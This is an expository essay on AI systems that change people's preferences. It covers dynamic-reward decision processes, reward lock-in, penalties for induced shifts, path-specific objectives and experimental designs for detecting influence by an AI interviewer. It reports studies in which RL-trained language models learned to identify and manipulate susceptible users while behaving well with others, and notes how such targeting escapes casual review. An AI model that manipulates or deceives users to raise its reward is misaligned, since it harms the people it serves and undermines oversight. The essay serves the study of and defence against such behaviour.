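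### A decision process in which the person changes

Engineers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues add the person to this description. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, is

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

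Here $S$ is the set of states of the outside world and $A$ the set of actions. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a cognitive state of the person, which includes anything that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The rule $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the probability of the next world state and cognitive state together, so one action can change both.

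In an ordinary decision process, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. A DR-MDP has no best policy until someone decides which cognitive state's reward function to use for evaluating each step. The decision is easy if one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous.

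In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts Bob in an influenced state for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the two actions as follows.

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | -100 |
| Influenced | -100 | 100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. If the system scores each step by his preferences at that step, three steps of conspiracy theories total $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, while three steps of doing nothing total $10 + 10 + 10 = 30$. The system therefore turns him into a conspiracy theorist, even though his natural preferences would score the same three steps at $-300$.

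Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this scoring rule, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Even if the numbers are right, defending the rule on the grounds that Bob ends up better off assumes that 100 points from influenced Bob are worth as much as 100 points from natural Bob, which is hard to establish when the two disagree about everything.

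Another of their examples makes the rule look worse. A person in her ordinary state gives the system 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influencing her. Once influenced, she gives it 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influencing her again. She prefers to be left alone in either state. Yet over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing her twice and then doing nothing earns $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$. The system therefore influences her, because she gives higher scores once influenced.

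### Keeping to the preferences the person started with

Scoring every step by the person's initial preferences comes closest to minimum modification. It gives the right result for natural Bob, because the system then leaves him alone.

However, the result depends on when the system learns Bob's preferences. If he already believed the conspiracy theories by then, showing him more scores 300 and doing nothing scores $-300$. If he later loses interest by chance, the system has an incentive to draw him back in, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again every month may not help, because Bob, once influenced, would ask to stay as he is. Armstrong's rule that an intervention must come first in its window doesn't help either, because whoever influenced Bob did so before the window opened.

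Lock-in can happen without any earlier manipulation. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot then encourages that thinking, even if he would have come to question it on his own. A learner that mistakes habits for preferences could also preserve habits the person already regrets. For example, it would keep a daily smoker supplied with cigarettes even if he wished he didn't smoke.

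The system may even obstruct harmless changes. In a cooking game the paper discusses, a player who at first cares only about delivering plates of soup comes to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot that maximises the player's initial reward function loses points if this happens, so it has an incentive to block the way to the onions, which would keep the player from learning that they might have liked handling them.

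Initial preferences can also favour changing the person. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that scores everything by his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every step at $-10$ once he is a poet.

### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

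Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including real-time and initial reward, across several small examples.

| Objective | How it judges the system's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | It rewards changing people into ones who give higher scores |
| Final reward | By the preferences they end up with | It rewards any influence that they endorse afterwards |
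| Initial reward | By the preferences they started with | It causes lock-in, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences they would have had if the system had done nothing | It can still make Derek a poet, and gives up on helping people improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but only among policies that leave those preferences evolving as they would have anyway | It often allows only inaction |
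| Myopic reward | By current preferences, looking one step ahead | It allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and it can still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | By every reward function the person could come to have, none of which may do worse than under inaction | It often allows only inaction |

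Final reward is the most permissive objective in Bob's case. With only one step left, showing him a conspiracy theory still scores 100, because the score is based on the preferences he has after seeing it.

ParetoUD, which the authors propose themselves, is much stricter. A policy $\pi$ passes only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score judged by $\theta$ throughout, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. From the policies that pass, the designer picks one that can't be improved for any of the person's selves without making it worse for another. This rules out converting Bob. It does allow an assistant to help Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, because all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. But most important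 changes in a life have some possible self who would object, and then the assistant can do nothing.

The failure of eight objectives doesn't prove that a ninth would fail, so the paper also makes a more general argument. It changes Bob's story but keeps his numbers. Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she rates a nudge at $-100$ and inaction at 10. When energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and inaction at $-100$. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but the two decision processes are mathematically identical. A rule based only on the numbers therefore can't produce the behaviour these people want in both cases.

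That argument is convincing, but the numbers leave out meta-preferences, which Armstrong wanted to keep. Diana may wish she were the kind of person who exercises, while Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't express such preferences directly. Asking people in advance which changes they would welcome could separate the two cases. It won't help once Bob has been influenced, because he would then say that he welcomes what happened to him.

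### Language models that learned whom to manipulate

Bob and Derek are invented, but language models have learned such strategies in training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings modelled on practical uses. The models reliably learned extreme ways of getting good feedback, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

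In an invented example, a decent, honest answer gets 3 out of 5 from everybody, and a manipulative one gets 5 from the 2% of users who are susceptible and 1 from the rest. A model that manipulates everyone averages $0.02 \times 5 + 0.98 \times 1 = 1.08$, so training would soon discourage this. A model that manipulates only the susceptible users averages $0.02 \times 5 + 0.98 \times 3 = 3.04$. This is barely above the 3.00 it would get from honest answers, so a company watching its average rating would hardly notice. But training can still push the model toward this targeting because its ratings from other users don't fall.

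Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how many real people are susceptible or how far a model could change them, but it does show that a model can learn to distinguish users by how easily they give in, without anyone asking it to. This is particularly bad for minimum modification because the model most manipulates the people whose preferences most need protection. It also makes manipulation easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads conversations with 20 randomly chosen users has about a 67% chance of seeing no susceptible user, since $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$.

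### Shortening the horizon

A system's optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose reward it takes into account. A shorter horizon can prevent influence that lowers reward at first and raises it later. Over $H$ steps, converting Bob earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$ and doing nothing earns $10H$. Conversion earns more only when $H$ is greater than $200/90$, or about 2.2, so a system with a horizon of one or two steps does not convert him.

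Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for simple settings with two cognitive states, where a person who enters the influenced state cannot leave it. If the long-run average reward is higher after the influence than it could be without it, influencing the person becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough, almost regardless of how much reward the system loses at first.

A short horizon also keeps a system from learning, during training, any form of persuasion that takes more steps than the horizon covers. But it makes the system ignore long-term harm too. Clickbait gets clicks but gradually makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that counts only immediate clicks keeps serving it, while one with a longer horizon may stop. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn how to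 make its users addicted.

It can be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Many recommenders choose each video separately and so appear to have a horizon of one, but they can behave as if they planned further ahead. Suppose a recommender picks the video with the longest predicted viewing session. The prediction covers everything the user will watch afterwards, including videos the recommender has yet to choose. Each time the company retrains the recommender on the resulting sessions, the predictions reflect its improved later choices. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session. Real recommenders are messier than their model, but a designer who wants a short horizon should check the period the metric covers as well as the number of steps the system plans.

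### Charging the system for preference shifts

A designer can instead leave the horizon long and penalise the system for changing people. This requires an estimate of how a new recommender would change its users before anyone uses it, and a standard for deciding which changes to penalise. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to get both.

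To make the estimate, they train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what people chose. At each step, the model estimates the user's current preferences and uses them to predict the next choice. To test a new recommender, the designer lets it choose what to show, has the model simulate the user's choice, and adds that choice to the history. Repeating these steps produces a forecast of how the user's preferences would develop. The method assumes that the designer knows how choices follow from preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't supply this kind of assumption.

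For the standard, the authors define "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be particularly harmful. The crudest version allows no change from the user's initial preferences. A better one allows "natural" shifts, which they approximate by simulating how the user would change with a recommender that picks items at random. The penalty compares the two sets of preferences:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

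Here $x_t$ is the item the user chooses at step $t$, $u_t^{\pi}$ stands for their preferences under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ stands for their preferences under the safe shift. Each product is the value the user gets from the item. If a user has come to value an angry political clip at 0.9 and would naturally have valued it at 0.2, choosing it adds 0.7 to the penalty. A cooking clip the user would value at 0.6 either way adds nothing.

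Subtracting the full penalty from the value of the angry clip leaves $0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$, the value the user would have given it without the recommender's influence. The same cancellation happens at every step, so a full penalty amounts to scoring the recommender by the user's natural preferences, as in the natural shifts objective. However, the penalty counts only the items the user chooses. If the recommender stops showing gardening videos and the user loses interest in gardening, the penalty doesn't include that change.

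The method was tested on simulated users whose preferences changed according to a model from earlier research. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. Preferences that changed naturally stayed more varied and drifted the other way. By the paper's measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender still generated engagement.

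The forecasting model, trained only on past interactions, predicted preference shifts almost as well as a method that knew the true rules of the simulation. This result is more useful than the recommender's good score on the measure it was trained to satisfy, which is unsurprising. But nobody knows the equivalent rules for real users, and a new recommender may lead people into situations that no earlier one produced. Forecasts are therefore least reliable for the recommenders that differ most from those people have already used.

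### What the person would be like without the system

Natural shifts and the constrained objective both compare the person with how they would have been if the system had done nothing. The comparison is attractive because designers don't have to say which preferences are good. They could apply it to any assistant by multiplying its usefulness score by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close the person's values are to what they would otherwise have been.

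Such a score penalises welcome learning. Someone who spends a month discussing the history of philosophy with an assistant will probably come out with different views, and may be grateful, but the score penalises that month as it would a month of propaganda. It can also reward an assistant for reversing a change in someone's views, which is worse than staying silent. If a woman gives up meat after a conversation with her assistant, the assistant can bring her closer to the baseline by talking her back into eating it. Carroll and colleagues object to both baseline objectives because using them means giving up on helping people improve beyond what would have happened naturally.

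The baseline also includes everyone else's influence. Suppose a man would have been won over by an extremist recruiter if he had no assistant. He is an extremist in the baseline, so an assistant that protects him from the recruiter moves him away from the baseline and loses points, even if he asked for protection. The score would favour an assistant that radicalised him itself over one that protected him. It is also unclear what would happen if the assistant did nothing, because its owner would probably replace it, and the replacement might change him too.

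The designer can avoid most of these problems with a much shorter comparison, by asking what the person would value a minute from now if the system froze for that minute. The man's values would be almost the same either way, so the assistant can filter the recruiter's messages if he asks it to. Once the woman has given up meat, her new view is part of the baseline, so the assistant has no reason to reverse it. But slow changes add up. If a shift of 0.1 points a week on a 10-point scale is too small to penalise, a person can move 5.2 points in a year without the system incurring any penalty.

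The long comparison could still serve as an alarm. Carroll and colleagues (2022) recommend flagging large departures from safe shifts for further investigation, and a human reviewer can tell a philosophy course from a propaganda campaign. This works only if the system is not rewarded for preventing the alarm from going off.

In 2026, Kanwal and Tran argued for abandoning the idea of a person untouched by technology and regulating how AI systems shape preferences over time. They want people to endorse the changes on reflection, and they want the changes to have a sound basis in knowledge, with limits on manipulation. They point out that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately, which people often consider legitimate. These standards would allow the philosophy course. But a thorough enough influence can change what a person endorses, which again raises the question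 of whose reflection counts.

Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and personal identity to lasting values. An elicitor could set a different limit for each layer. A music service can hardly avoid changing which songs someone wants to hear this week, so penalising that heavily would be pointless. But it has no need to change how its listeners see themselves or how they vote.

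### Ignoring reward that comes through the person

Penalties require someone to measure how much a person has changed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose instead to design the system so that it gains nothing from changing the person. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to cause harm by influencing it deliberately. Political beliefs are one of their examples. Nobody wants to write a reward function for the correct political beliefs or to have a recommender that benefits from changing them.

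The method is a calculation about each possible action $a$. The designer picks a default action $\bar a$ and works out how the delicate state $Z$ would develop after it. The system then scores $a$ by the total reward it would bring if everything else responded to $a$ while $Z$ developed as it would have after $\bar a$. In their notation, this score is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}, a}$$

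where $\pi$ is the policy that the system expects to follow later.

Suppose a news feed must choose between an angry article and a useful one. The angry article earns 5 in clicks today and leaves the reader angrier, so tomorrow's feed earns 8 instead of 4. The useful article earns 6 today and doesn't affect the reader's mood. Ordinary scoring ranks the angry article higher, by $5 + 8 = 13$ to $6 + 4 = 10$. The path-specific score is calculated as if tomorrow's reader were in the mood they would have been in after the default action, so the angry article gets only $5 + 4 = 9$, less than the useful article's 10.

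In terms of causal diagrams, this removes the system's instrumental control incentive over the reader's mood. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the term with a thought experiment in which the system can set the reader's mood separately from all its other effects. The system has the incentive if its reward depends on how it sets the mood. Under the path-specific score, the reward doesn't depend on this, because the score excludes effects that pass through the mood. Farquhar and colleagues present the method as a general form of several earlier proposals, including Armstrong and colleagues' work on online reward learning.

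A system with no incentive to make someone angry may still do so. If a useful article happened to be upsetting, the feed would still show it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people hear influences from many directions and can think critically about them. That is less plausible for someone who gets most of their news and advice from a single assistant. Farquhar and colleagues test their approach in a simulated recommender, and Carroll and colleagues cite that simulation as evidence that many real settings aren't stable in this sense.

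The score is also hard to estimate. Experiments can't identify it for effects that extend beyond a single time step, because nobody can observe a reader who has seen the angry article but whose mood has developed as if they hadn't. The designer therefore needs a causal model of the reader, and errors in that model can bring the incentive back.

Derek's case shows another problem with ignoring what happens inside a person. If the default is to leave him alone, the assistant scores every later step by the wishes he would have had without its influence, which are those of an ambitious man who has never tried poetry. It encourages him to become a poet, and he is miserable. His misery affects the score only by changing his preferences, so the calculation excludes it along with any benefit from manipulating him. The designer could count losses from preference changes and exclude only the gains,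 but then the assistant would have an incentive to convince Derek that he is happy.

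## Testing an elicitation for influence

A designer who removes a system's reason to steer, or limits how far it may change people, relies on a model of the system and a model of the person. Either model may be wrong, so an evaluator should also check people's answers for signs of influence. Suppose a regional government uses an AI interviewer to ask residents whether they prefer new wind turbines on a ridge or out at sea. The evaluator has to plan the tests before the first interview, because most of the tests need people whom the interviewer treats differently or hasn't spoken to.

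### Varying the wording and the order

The simplest test is to write several versions of the question and assign them to people at random. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong expected people's reactions to depend on how a question is phrased, when it is asked and who asks it, so the evaluator can randomise all three. Half the residents might hear "on the ridge or at sea" and the other half "at sea or on the ridge". If the two groups' answers differ by more than sampling error, the order of the options influenced them.

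Two versions of a question are sometimes different questions. In *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, a study of medicinal cannabis, half the participants estimated what percentage of medical scientists think cannabis is effective for chronic pain. The other half rated how far they agreed that there was a consensus among those scientists. Someone could sensibly estimate 70% and still deny that there is a consensus. An evaluator who finds a gap between two versions should check whether they have the same meaning before attributing the gap to wording.

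The test misses any influence that the versions share. If every version calls the turbines "industrial", the groups' answers may match even though the word has shifted all of them. A difference between groups also doesn't show which version is closer to what people would have said unprompted. If the interviewer composes its own questions, the evaluator can't list the versions in advance, but can still assign some residents to a fixed script and compare their answers with the others'.

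### Asking again after a delay

A retest some weeks later helps to detect influence that wears off, such as the effect of a cheerful interviewer. To detect influence that lasts, the evaluator also needs a second group that nobody has asked before. In an invented example, 60% of a group of residents choose the ridge in March, and the same share of that group chooses it in April, but only 48% of a new random group choose it in April. Both groups lived through the same month of news, so the March interview probably changed what people said, and they stuck to their answers. Without the new group, the evaluator would have assumed that the residents already had a settled preference before the interview.

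Suppose instead that the figure falls to 48% among the retested residents but is 60% in the new group. Then the first answer may have been partly temporary, or a month of thought may have changed people's minds for good reasons. The retest can't distinguish these explanations, so it can't settle tailcalled's question of whether the original answer is the suspect one.

The evaluator should also vary whether the same interviewer or a different one conducts the repeat interview. A resident who remembers telling an interviewer that she favours the ridge has a reason to give that interviewer the same answer again. *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953), a large study by the National Opinion Research Center, compared how reliably people repeated their answers to the same interviewer and to a different one.

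### Comparing the people asked with people left alone

Comparing interviewed residents with residents who were not interviewed can show whether the interview changes what people later do. The region could draw two random groups, interview one, and later count how many people in each attend a planning meeting or sign a petition. The count should come from existing records, because a follow-up questionnaire would also prompt the group that was not interviewed. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) recommends using such records in medical trials, and measuring all groups identically where researchers have to take measurements. It also warns that asking too many questions can make more people drop out of one group than another, which biases the comparison.

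*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used an untouched group in this way. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery win to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, knowing that the experimenters would carry out the winner's decision. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money.

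The experimenters recruited 150 people for each of these conditions. By a standard calculation, this gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, but measurement effects are usually much smaller. Miles and colleagues found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations in health trials, and an evaluator would need about 4,400 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting an effect that size. A null result from a few hundred people therefore does little to rule out small effects.

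### The Solomon four-group design

In a before-and-after comparison, researchers ask people a question, give them a treatment, and ask again. The psychologist Richard Solomon saw that the first question might change how people respond to the treatment. His design randomly assigns people to four groups. Two groups answer the first question and two don't, and one group in each pair receives the treatment. All four groups answer at the end.

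*Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) reviewed ten such studies. One, by Kvalem and colleagues in Norway, trained secondary school students to teach sex education to their peers. Six months later, the students who had had sex before the study reported whether they had used a condom the last time they had sex.

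| | Answered a questionnaire first | No questionnaire first |
|---|---|---|
| Received the training | 51 of 73 (70%) | 21 of 49 (43%) |
| No training | 76 of 148 (51%) | 69 of 133 (52%) |
| Difference | +19 points | -9 points |

The bottom row shows the effect of the questionnaire alone, about one point. In an ordinary trial, everyone would have filled in the questionnaire, and the training would have appeared to produce a 19-point improvement. Among students who hadn't filled it in, the trained group did 9 points worse than the untrained group. Kvalem and colleagues concluded that the training worked only when the 80 questions had first made students reflect on their own behaviour.

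The gap between the two differences is about 28 points, but a rough 95% interval runs from 7 to 49, even before allowing for the grouping of students by class. The pattern was weaker and no longer statistically significant after twelve months, and the groups seem to have lost different shares of their students. The raw figures from a trial of home visits to encourage cervical screening among Cherokee women showed the opposite pattern. The visits raised reported attendance by 6 points among women whom researchers had interviewed first and by 13 among the rest. McCambridge and colleagues found too few good studies to say whether first measurements generally bias trials.

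For the turbines, the treatment could be a recording of the noise. The design would then show whether asking for an opinion beforehand changes how the recording affects people. The design could also compare two explanations instead of one explanation with none. *Awareness, Understanding and HIV Stigma in Response to Undetectable = Untransmittable Messages* compared two framings of a message about HIV, one about protection and one about risk, each with and without a first test.

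*Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults* followed the usual analysis, which checks whether the first question altered the treatment's effect and, if it didn't, estimates the overall effect. This check is weak because, with four equal groups, the difference between the treatment effects with and without the first question has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting that difference therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The design also can't detect any influence of the final question, because all four groups answer it. French and colleagues would reserve the design for trials in which several features suggest a serious problem.

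### Giving the asker opposite stakes

The tests so far concern the questions, and would work equally well for a paper survey. Armstrong proposed a criterion for the system that asks the questions. He suggested that in an honest learning process, people's final values shouldn't depend sensitively on the AI's initial values.

He starts with a system that pursues whatever goal people agree to. Suppose a designer multiplies all the points for one goal by ten. Once people have agreed on a goal, this doesn't change the best way to pursue it. So if the system can't influence people, the multiplication shouldn't change what they agree to. If it can influence them, it has a reason to push them towards the goal with more points. A change in people's final values would then reveal the influence, even if nobody knew their original values.

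An evaluator can turn this into an experiment with two otherwise identical interviewers. One gains when a resident chooses the ridge (A) and the other when a resident chooses the sea (B). Chance decides who talks to which. With invented numbers, suppose that each interviews 400 people, and 58% choose A when the asker gains from A, against 49% when it gains from B. The difference is 9 points, and its standard error is

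$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{400} + \frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{400}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points. The 95% interval is $9 \pm 1.96 \times 3.5$, or about 2 to 16 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, so the stakes probably affected the answers, though the evaluator can't say whether the effect is trivial or large.

Equal results wouldn't have shown that the interviewers had no influence. Let $p$ be the share who would have chosen A without any influence, $c$ the push that both interviewers give towards A, and $s$ the push that each gives towards its own side. If the pushes simply add up, the two results are

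$$p + c + s \quad \text{and} \quad p + c - s$$

and the difference is $2s$. The common push cancels. In the example, $s$ is 4.5 points and $p + c$ is 53.5%, but the true share could be 53.5% or 40%. If both interviewers open with a photograph of the ridge at sunset, the experiment can't detect what the photograph did. Another 400 people who answer a plain written question would help, though they too would share any influence in the written words.

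Armstrong noticed a worse version of this problem. A system might turn people into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests, which would serve it under almost any initial values. If it then suggested the same thing in both groups, their results would match despite the influence. To check for this, a different interviewer could later recommend the option each resident rejected, and we could see whether residents who talked to the AI switch more often than those who didn't.

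The averages can also hide influence on a few people. If each interviewer won over only a susceptible 2% of residents, like the users whom Williams and Carroll's models targeted, the results would differ by 2 points at most, well below the standard error. The difference may be larger within smaller groups chosen in advance, such as people who live alone.

The two interviewers have to be identical except for their stakes. If the designers train each one separately, any difference between them could come from luck in training, and interviewing more residents won't rule that out. The designers need to train several interviewers of each kind and treat them, as well as the residents, as a sample. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which 1,035 people talked to assistants that either supported their wellbeing or subtly steered them towards something that benefited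 the system's owner. That is a good way to study harmful incentives, but the two kinds of assistant differed in more than their stakes in the answer.

The interviewer might also bias the record without changing anyone's mind. NORC examined this by looking at which arguments for and against the military draft 32 interviewers wrote down from similarly mixed answers. It compared the interviewers who favoured the draft with those who did not. The evaluator should keep transcripts and have somebody with no stake in the result code them.

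A designer who claims to have removed the incentive to steer can test this by keeping the safeguard in place and varying only how much the system is rewarded for each outcome. If the safeguard works, people's answers shouldn't change. A clear difference would suggest that the learning process is riggable. Because the experiment deliberately exposes people to steering, the evaluator should run it on a separate sample, choose a topic where a lasting change would do little harm, and tell participants about the steering afterwards.

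### Whether people's approval can certify the result

Asking people afterwards whether they feel the interview treated them fairly is an unreliable test, because the interview may affect their answer. Steven Byrnes points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that a brainwashed person is by definition happy to have been brainwashed. He therefore thinks the judgement should come beforehand.

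Approval given beforehand may not be informed. Armstrong warned that when people accept a pleasant ten-minute conversation, it is hard to tell how much their acceptance depends on understanding the consequences. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that people do consent to having their minds changed, as in therapy or life coaching, and that this makes some cases clear. Another replied that a fair number of people who consent to coaching or therapy later feel manipulated. People who consent to coaching are predicting how the coach will act, and their consent doesn't cover everything the coach may go on to do.

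Telling people more before they judge an assistant's advice helps to some extent. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to an assistant that researchers had instructed to use manipulative tactics for a hidden purpose. Participants described in their own words what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve. The researchers then revealed the purpose and asked them to evaluate the advice again. Approval after such a disclosure is better evidence of a person's preferences than approval given without knowing the purpose. But the disclosure is itself an intervention, and people who learn that an assistant was manipulating them may reject good advice.

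Regret is still more informative than approval, because an interviewer that steers people has a reason to leave them satisfied and usually none to leave them sorry. For a positive verdict, the evaluator would do better to ask people the interviewer has never spoken to. They could read some transcripts, learn how far the interviewer can move answers when it has a stake, and say which of its methods they would accept. They might be wrong about what is good for the residents, but the interviewer won't have shaped their judgement.

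### Whether manipulation can be defined without knowing the person's values

The opposite-stakes test measures influence, but some influence is welcome. To condemn an interviewer for manipulation, an evaluator must be able to distinguish it from explanation. In *How much can value learning be disentangled*, Armstrong doubted that anyone could do this without using human values.

An honest expert simplifies an explanation, leaves out details and emphasises whatever helps the listener. A skilled manipulator also simplifies, omits and emphasises selectively. Truthfulness doesn't distinguish them, since someone can manipulate people with true statements, or even with the whole truth in a well-chosen order. The remaining difference seems to be whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. But understanding is hard to measure, and rewarding a system for it gives the system a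 reason to produce particular states of mind, which was the original worry.

One commenter gave an example in which improving a person's understanding isn't enough. Suppose a woman can play either of two slot machines. She expects the left one to pay 1 on average and the right one to pay 2, but they really pay 1/2 and 2/3. She is too optimistic about both, but she chooses the better one. Then somebody shows her a long run of results from the right machine. She correctly learns that it pays 2/3, so she switches to the left one, which she still believes pays 1. Everything she was shown was true and her beliefs became more accurate, but she now earns 1/6 less per play on average. The commenter would call this manipulation if the person who showed her the results intended it.

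The same commenter thought Armstrong had shown only that naive definitions fail, not that no definition exists. Another commenter didn't find measuring understanding very mysterious, because teachers manage it. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so people rely on part of their values when they call it teaching. The commenter then suggested listing what counts as explaining and forbidding everything else, as computer security experts do when they reject by default. Armstrong thought explanation could be defined, but wasn't confident that explanation without manipulation could be.

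Armstrong's doubts are less of a problem if the definition needs only some human values. A reply to his similar argument in *General alignment plus human values or alignment via human* grants that words such as "dangerous" depend on human values but denies that a safe system must therefore include all human values. Armstrong said that these concepts weren't fully independent of values but didn't require a full account of them. He also thought designers could ban extreme practices even without a sharp boundary.

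Another approach avoids judging the outcome as far as possible. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) considers four features: an incentive to change the person, intent, covertness and harm. Including harm requires a value judgment, because someone has to decide which influences are harmful. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) builds on the other three. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour earns it more reward in training, and intent if one can understand the system as planning how the behaviour will affect some objective. Covertness is how unaware the person is of how the system is trying to change them, and it separates manipulation from persuasion.

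An evaluator can test parts of this definition. Comparing answers under opposite stakes shows whether an incentive affects them, and asking people what the assistant was trying to achieve gives some idea of how covert its influence was. But nobody knows every detail of how a good teacher is influencing them, so somebody has to decide how much concealment is too much. Influence can also be overwhelming even when it is open.

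Byrnes doubts that any definition of manipulation will hold for a very capable AI. He argues that people ordinarily think of manipulation as someone else's free will acting through them, an idea that makes less sense the better one can predict what causes their choices. One commenter replied that deception, at least, can be defined without free will, as one party telling another something false or partial and the other acting on it in a way that serves the first party's preferences.

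One alternative Byrnes reviews is an AI that doesn't care what the person ends up wanting. He finds that it fits ordinary intuitions well, but rejects it because he wants AI systems to explain difficult truths to people, and a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands. That objection is much weaker for an elicitor. An interviewer with a short question about turbines has little to teach, so it loses little by being indifferent to the answer. The evaluator can then check for indifference without knowing what residents value, but still has to make value judgments about how long an explanation to allow and whether a 2-point difference is small enough to ignore.

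### What an elicitation report should disclose

Readers of the results can judge these choices only if they know about them. A report on an elicitation should therefore state:

- whose reactions the elicitor set out to record, at what moment and within what window, and what the same system had shown or said to those people before
- how the elicitor recruited people and what they signed, since *In randomization we trust?* notes that even signing a consent form may strengthen someone's commitment to change
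- every wording, order and explanation that people received, who or what asked, and at what time
- how many versions the system could choose from, and what it knew about each person when it chose
- what the system, and the organisation that runs it, stood to gain from each answer
- which answers came from people and which from predictions, and how the elicitor checked the predictions
- the results for each version separately, before any averaging
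- which tests for influence the elicitor planned in advance, with the size of each difference, its interval and the smallest effect the test could reliably have detected
- how many people dropped out of each group or were excluded from it, and why
- who turned conversations into recorded answers, and whether they knew which answer the system gained from
- when people gave their approval, and what they knew about the system's stakes at the time
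- what kinds of influence the elicitor regarded as acceptable, and who decided
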